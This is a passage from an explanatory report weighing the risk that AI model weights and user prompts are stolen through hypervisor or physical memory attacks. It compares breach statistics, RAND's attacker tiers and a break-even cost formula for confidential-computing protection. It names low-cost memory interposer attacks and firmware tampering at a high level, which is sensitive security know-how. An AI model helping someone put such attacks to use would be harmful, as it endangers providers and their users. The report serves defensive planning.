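| Reading memory through the hypervisor | One well-documented campaign, Fire Ant, which took passwords | One server's prompts, or all the weights | Yes, unless the attacker can exploit a flaw or leak in the protection |
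| Memory-bus tap or forged attestation | None known outside the laboratory | All the weights, and the prompts of every user sent to a false server | Only partly on current servers |

The more common ways of losing model weights generally do less damage. This pattern doesn't hold for prompts, because leaving a log database open is a common kind of mistake and potentially causes the largest leak.

### When the attacker is a state

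Spies use many of the same methods as criminals. Verizon attributes close to 15% of breaches by outsiders to state-affiliated groups. About a quarter of the espionage incidents in its data involved deceiving people, sometimes through fake recruitment that got employees to reveal internal information or install malware. Mandiant also investigated North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under false identities, and a state that can place someone on the staff this way may not need to tap a memory bus.

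The ranking changes when a valuable target has closed the easier routes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US policy research institute RAND, listed 38 ways to steal weights and sorted attackers into five levels of capability. These ranged from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to a leading state running a top-priority operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND published the study before the recent cheap interposers appeared. TEE.fail's tap cost less than $1,000 and DDRop's device cost $159, so both fall within the amateur's budget. Getting the equipment into a guarded building and controlling the host's software are harder, and a state is far better placed than an amateur to do both.

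Current servers only partly meet RAND's call for TEEs that resist physical attacks, and Mishra tells customers that TEEs won't protect them from a state that can tamper with the supply chain. For the developer of a leading model, physical attacks on memory therefore deserve to rank much higher among threats than the breach statistics suggest. Today's confidential computing is weakest against these attacks.

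### A break-even calculation

A company can ask how likely an attack must be before protection is worth its price. The formula is:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (loss × share of attacks stopped)

As an illustration, suppose that protection costs $5 million a year, that stolen weights would cost the company $1 billion, and that the protection stops half of the attacks that go through memory:

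$5 million ÷ ($1 billion × 0.5) = 1%

The protection pays for itself if the yearly probability of such an attack without it is above 1%. All of these numbers are invented, and changing any one changes the result a good deal.

| Case | Yearly cost | Loss | Share stopped | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5 million | $1 billion | 50% | 1% |
| Costlier protection | $20 million | $1 billion | 50% | 4% |
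| Less valuable model | $5 million | $100 million | 50% | 10% |
| More valuable model | $5 million | $10 billion | 50% | 0.1% |
| Attackers who can often get around the protection | $5 million | $1 billion | 10% | 5% |
| Attackers who seldom can | $5 million | $1 billion | 90% | 0.56% |

The cost depends largely on how much confidential mode slows the servers. If a company spends $500 million a year on servers, a 1% slowdown costs about $5 million. The 7.5% slowdown in NVIDIA's worst result would cost $37.5 million and raise the break-even probability to 7.5%. A company should measure the slowdown on its own workload before deciding.

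The probability in this formula should be the chance of losing the weights through memory, not by any route. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance each year of losing its weights by any route, and that one theft in 20 would go through memory, the relevant probability is 0.5%. The protection would then save an expected $2.5 million a year for its $5 million cost.

The share of losses that the protection prevents is also easy to overestimate, because a thief who can't read memory may try another method. If half of the blocked attackers then stole the weights with an administrator's password, the protection would prevent only a quarter of the losses, and the break-even probability would rise from 1% to 2%.

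On the other hand, the formula leaves out some benefits. For example, releasing the weights' key only after attestation also helps against someone who copies the encrypted disk. In the formula, a 1% chance of losing $1 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $10 million, but a company that could not survive the larger loss would reasonably pay more to avoid that risk.

### Basic security or hardware protection first

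Most of the data supports spending on other defenses before memory encryption. The full edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "human and systemic failures". *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), notes that 83% of incidents in which attackers gained higher privileges involved no exploited vulnerability. CIS publishes standards for secure configuration and so has an interest in promoting them, but the figure comes from Verizon's data.

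Much of this work is unfinished even where the remedy is well known. In one of Verizon's datasets, only 23% of outside suppliers had fully fixed missing or weak multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity besides a password) on their cloud accounts. Some remedies are also cheap. Verizon reports that simply reviewing employees' recent activity when they resign has caught numerous breaches, and this might help against someone preparing to take documents to a competitor.

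The same formula shows why the order matters. Suppose $5 million spent on stronger logins would stop half of the attacks that rely on stolen passwords, and that such attacks have a 5% yearly chance of costing the company its weights. The expected saving is:

5% × 50% × $1 billion = $25 million a year

If the yearly chance of an attack through memory were 1.2%, spending the same amount on memory protection would save an expected $6 million. A company that can afford only one should improve its logins. But memory protection still saves more than it costs in this example, so a company with enough money and staff should do both.

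Supporters of hardware protection can also point out that basic security has limits. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before. In four years of Verizon's data, 60% to 70% of these flaws were still open a week after detection, regardless of how many flaws there were or how mature the organisation was. Verizon suggests that this may be close to a practical limit. If so, some intruders will always get in, and a layer that keeps working after they take over the hypervisor is valuable.

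They also argue that waiting for statistics on memory inspection would be a mistake. A company normally learns from its own incidents and spends more where it has lost data, but it can't learn this way from an attack that leaves no trace. By the time stolen weights turn up elsewhere, it is too late to prevent the harm.

This second argument is sound but can justify too much, since it applies to any undetectable attack, however unlikely. The break-even calculation helps limit it by showing how likely an attack must be to justify protection. A company whose model is worth $100 million would have to expect an attack through memory about once every ten years, which seems hard to defend on present evidence. For a model worth $10 billion, once every thousand years is enough, and a developer that has drawn the attention of foreign intelligence services could hardly rule that out.

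A user with sensitive prompts can't improve the provider's passwords or fix its databases, so comparing the two kinds of spending doesn't help them much. If they mainly worry about the provider itself, confidential inference with strict limits on logging addresses that more directly than another promise of good security. They still have to consider what can leak from inside the protected area.

### Whether AI-driven discovery of flaws changes the rates

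These statistics mostly cover the period before AI became very good at finding software flaws. Verizon's breach data ends in October 2025, and Verizon updated its discussion of the subject before publication because the models had advanced so much by April 2026. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

Attackers were already using AI, but mostly for familiar tasks. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users it had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI-assisted methods of breaking into victims' systems, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Fewer than 2.5% of all techniques observed were rare, meaning at most one known hacking tool used them. One of the less common techniques was tampering with the firmware that starts a computer, which an outsider would need to do to carry out Fabricked or Mior.

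Phishing's share of breaches barely changed despite this help. The share caused by exploited flaws may change more, because defenders were already falling behind on fixes before the latest models appeared. The median organisation had 16 known exploited flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 to 43 days. If AI finds flaws faster than people can install the fixes, exploitation will probably account for more than the 31% of breaches in Verizon's data.

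The change may be slower than the number of new discoveries suggests. Among the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day, 80% dated from before 2024. Many organisations are still exposed through old flaws that have long had a fix, so new discoveries add less to their risk.

AI would affect memory inspection mainly through hypervisors. If it makes it easier to escape from a guest or take over a management server, more intruders will be able to read other guests' memory. In the break-even example's starting case, a rise in the yearly probability from 0.6% to 1.2% would be enough to make the protection worthwhile.

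The same tools can also search for flaws in the protection itself, including those in Intel's TDX module and AMD's security firmware. Even if defenders find these flaws first, customers still depend on timely updates. That favours large AI companies, which can update servers and attestation policies quickly, over a hospital with a few machines.

AI will probably change physical attacks the least. An AI system might help someone design a better interposer, but DDRop's designs are already public, and the attacker still has to install the device in the server.
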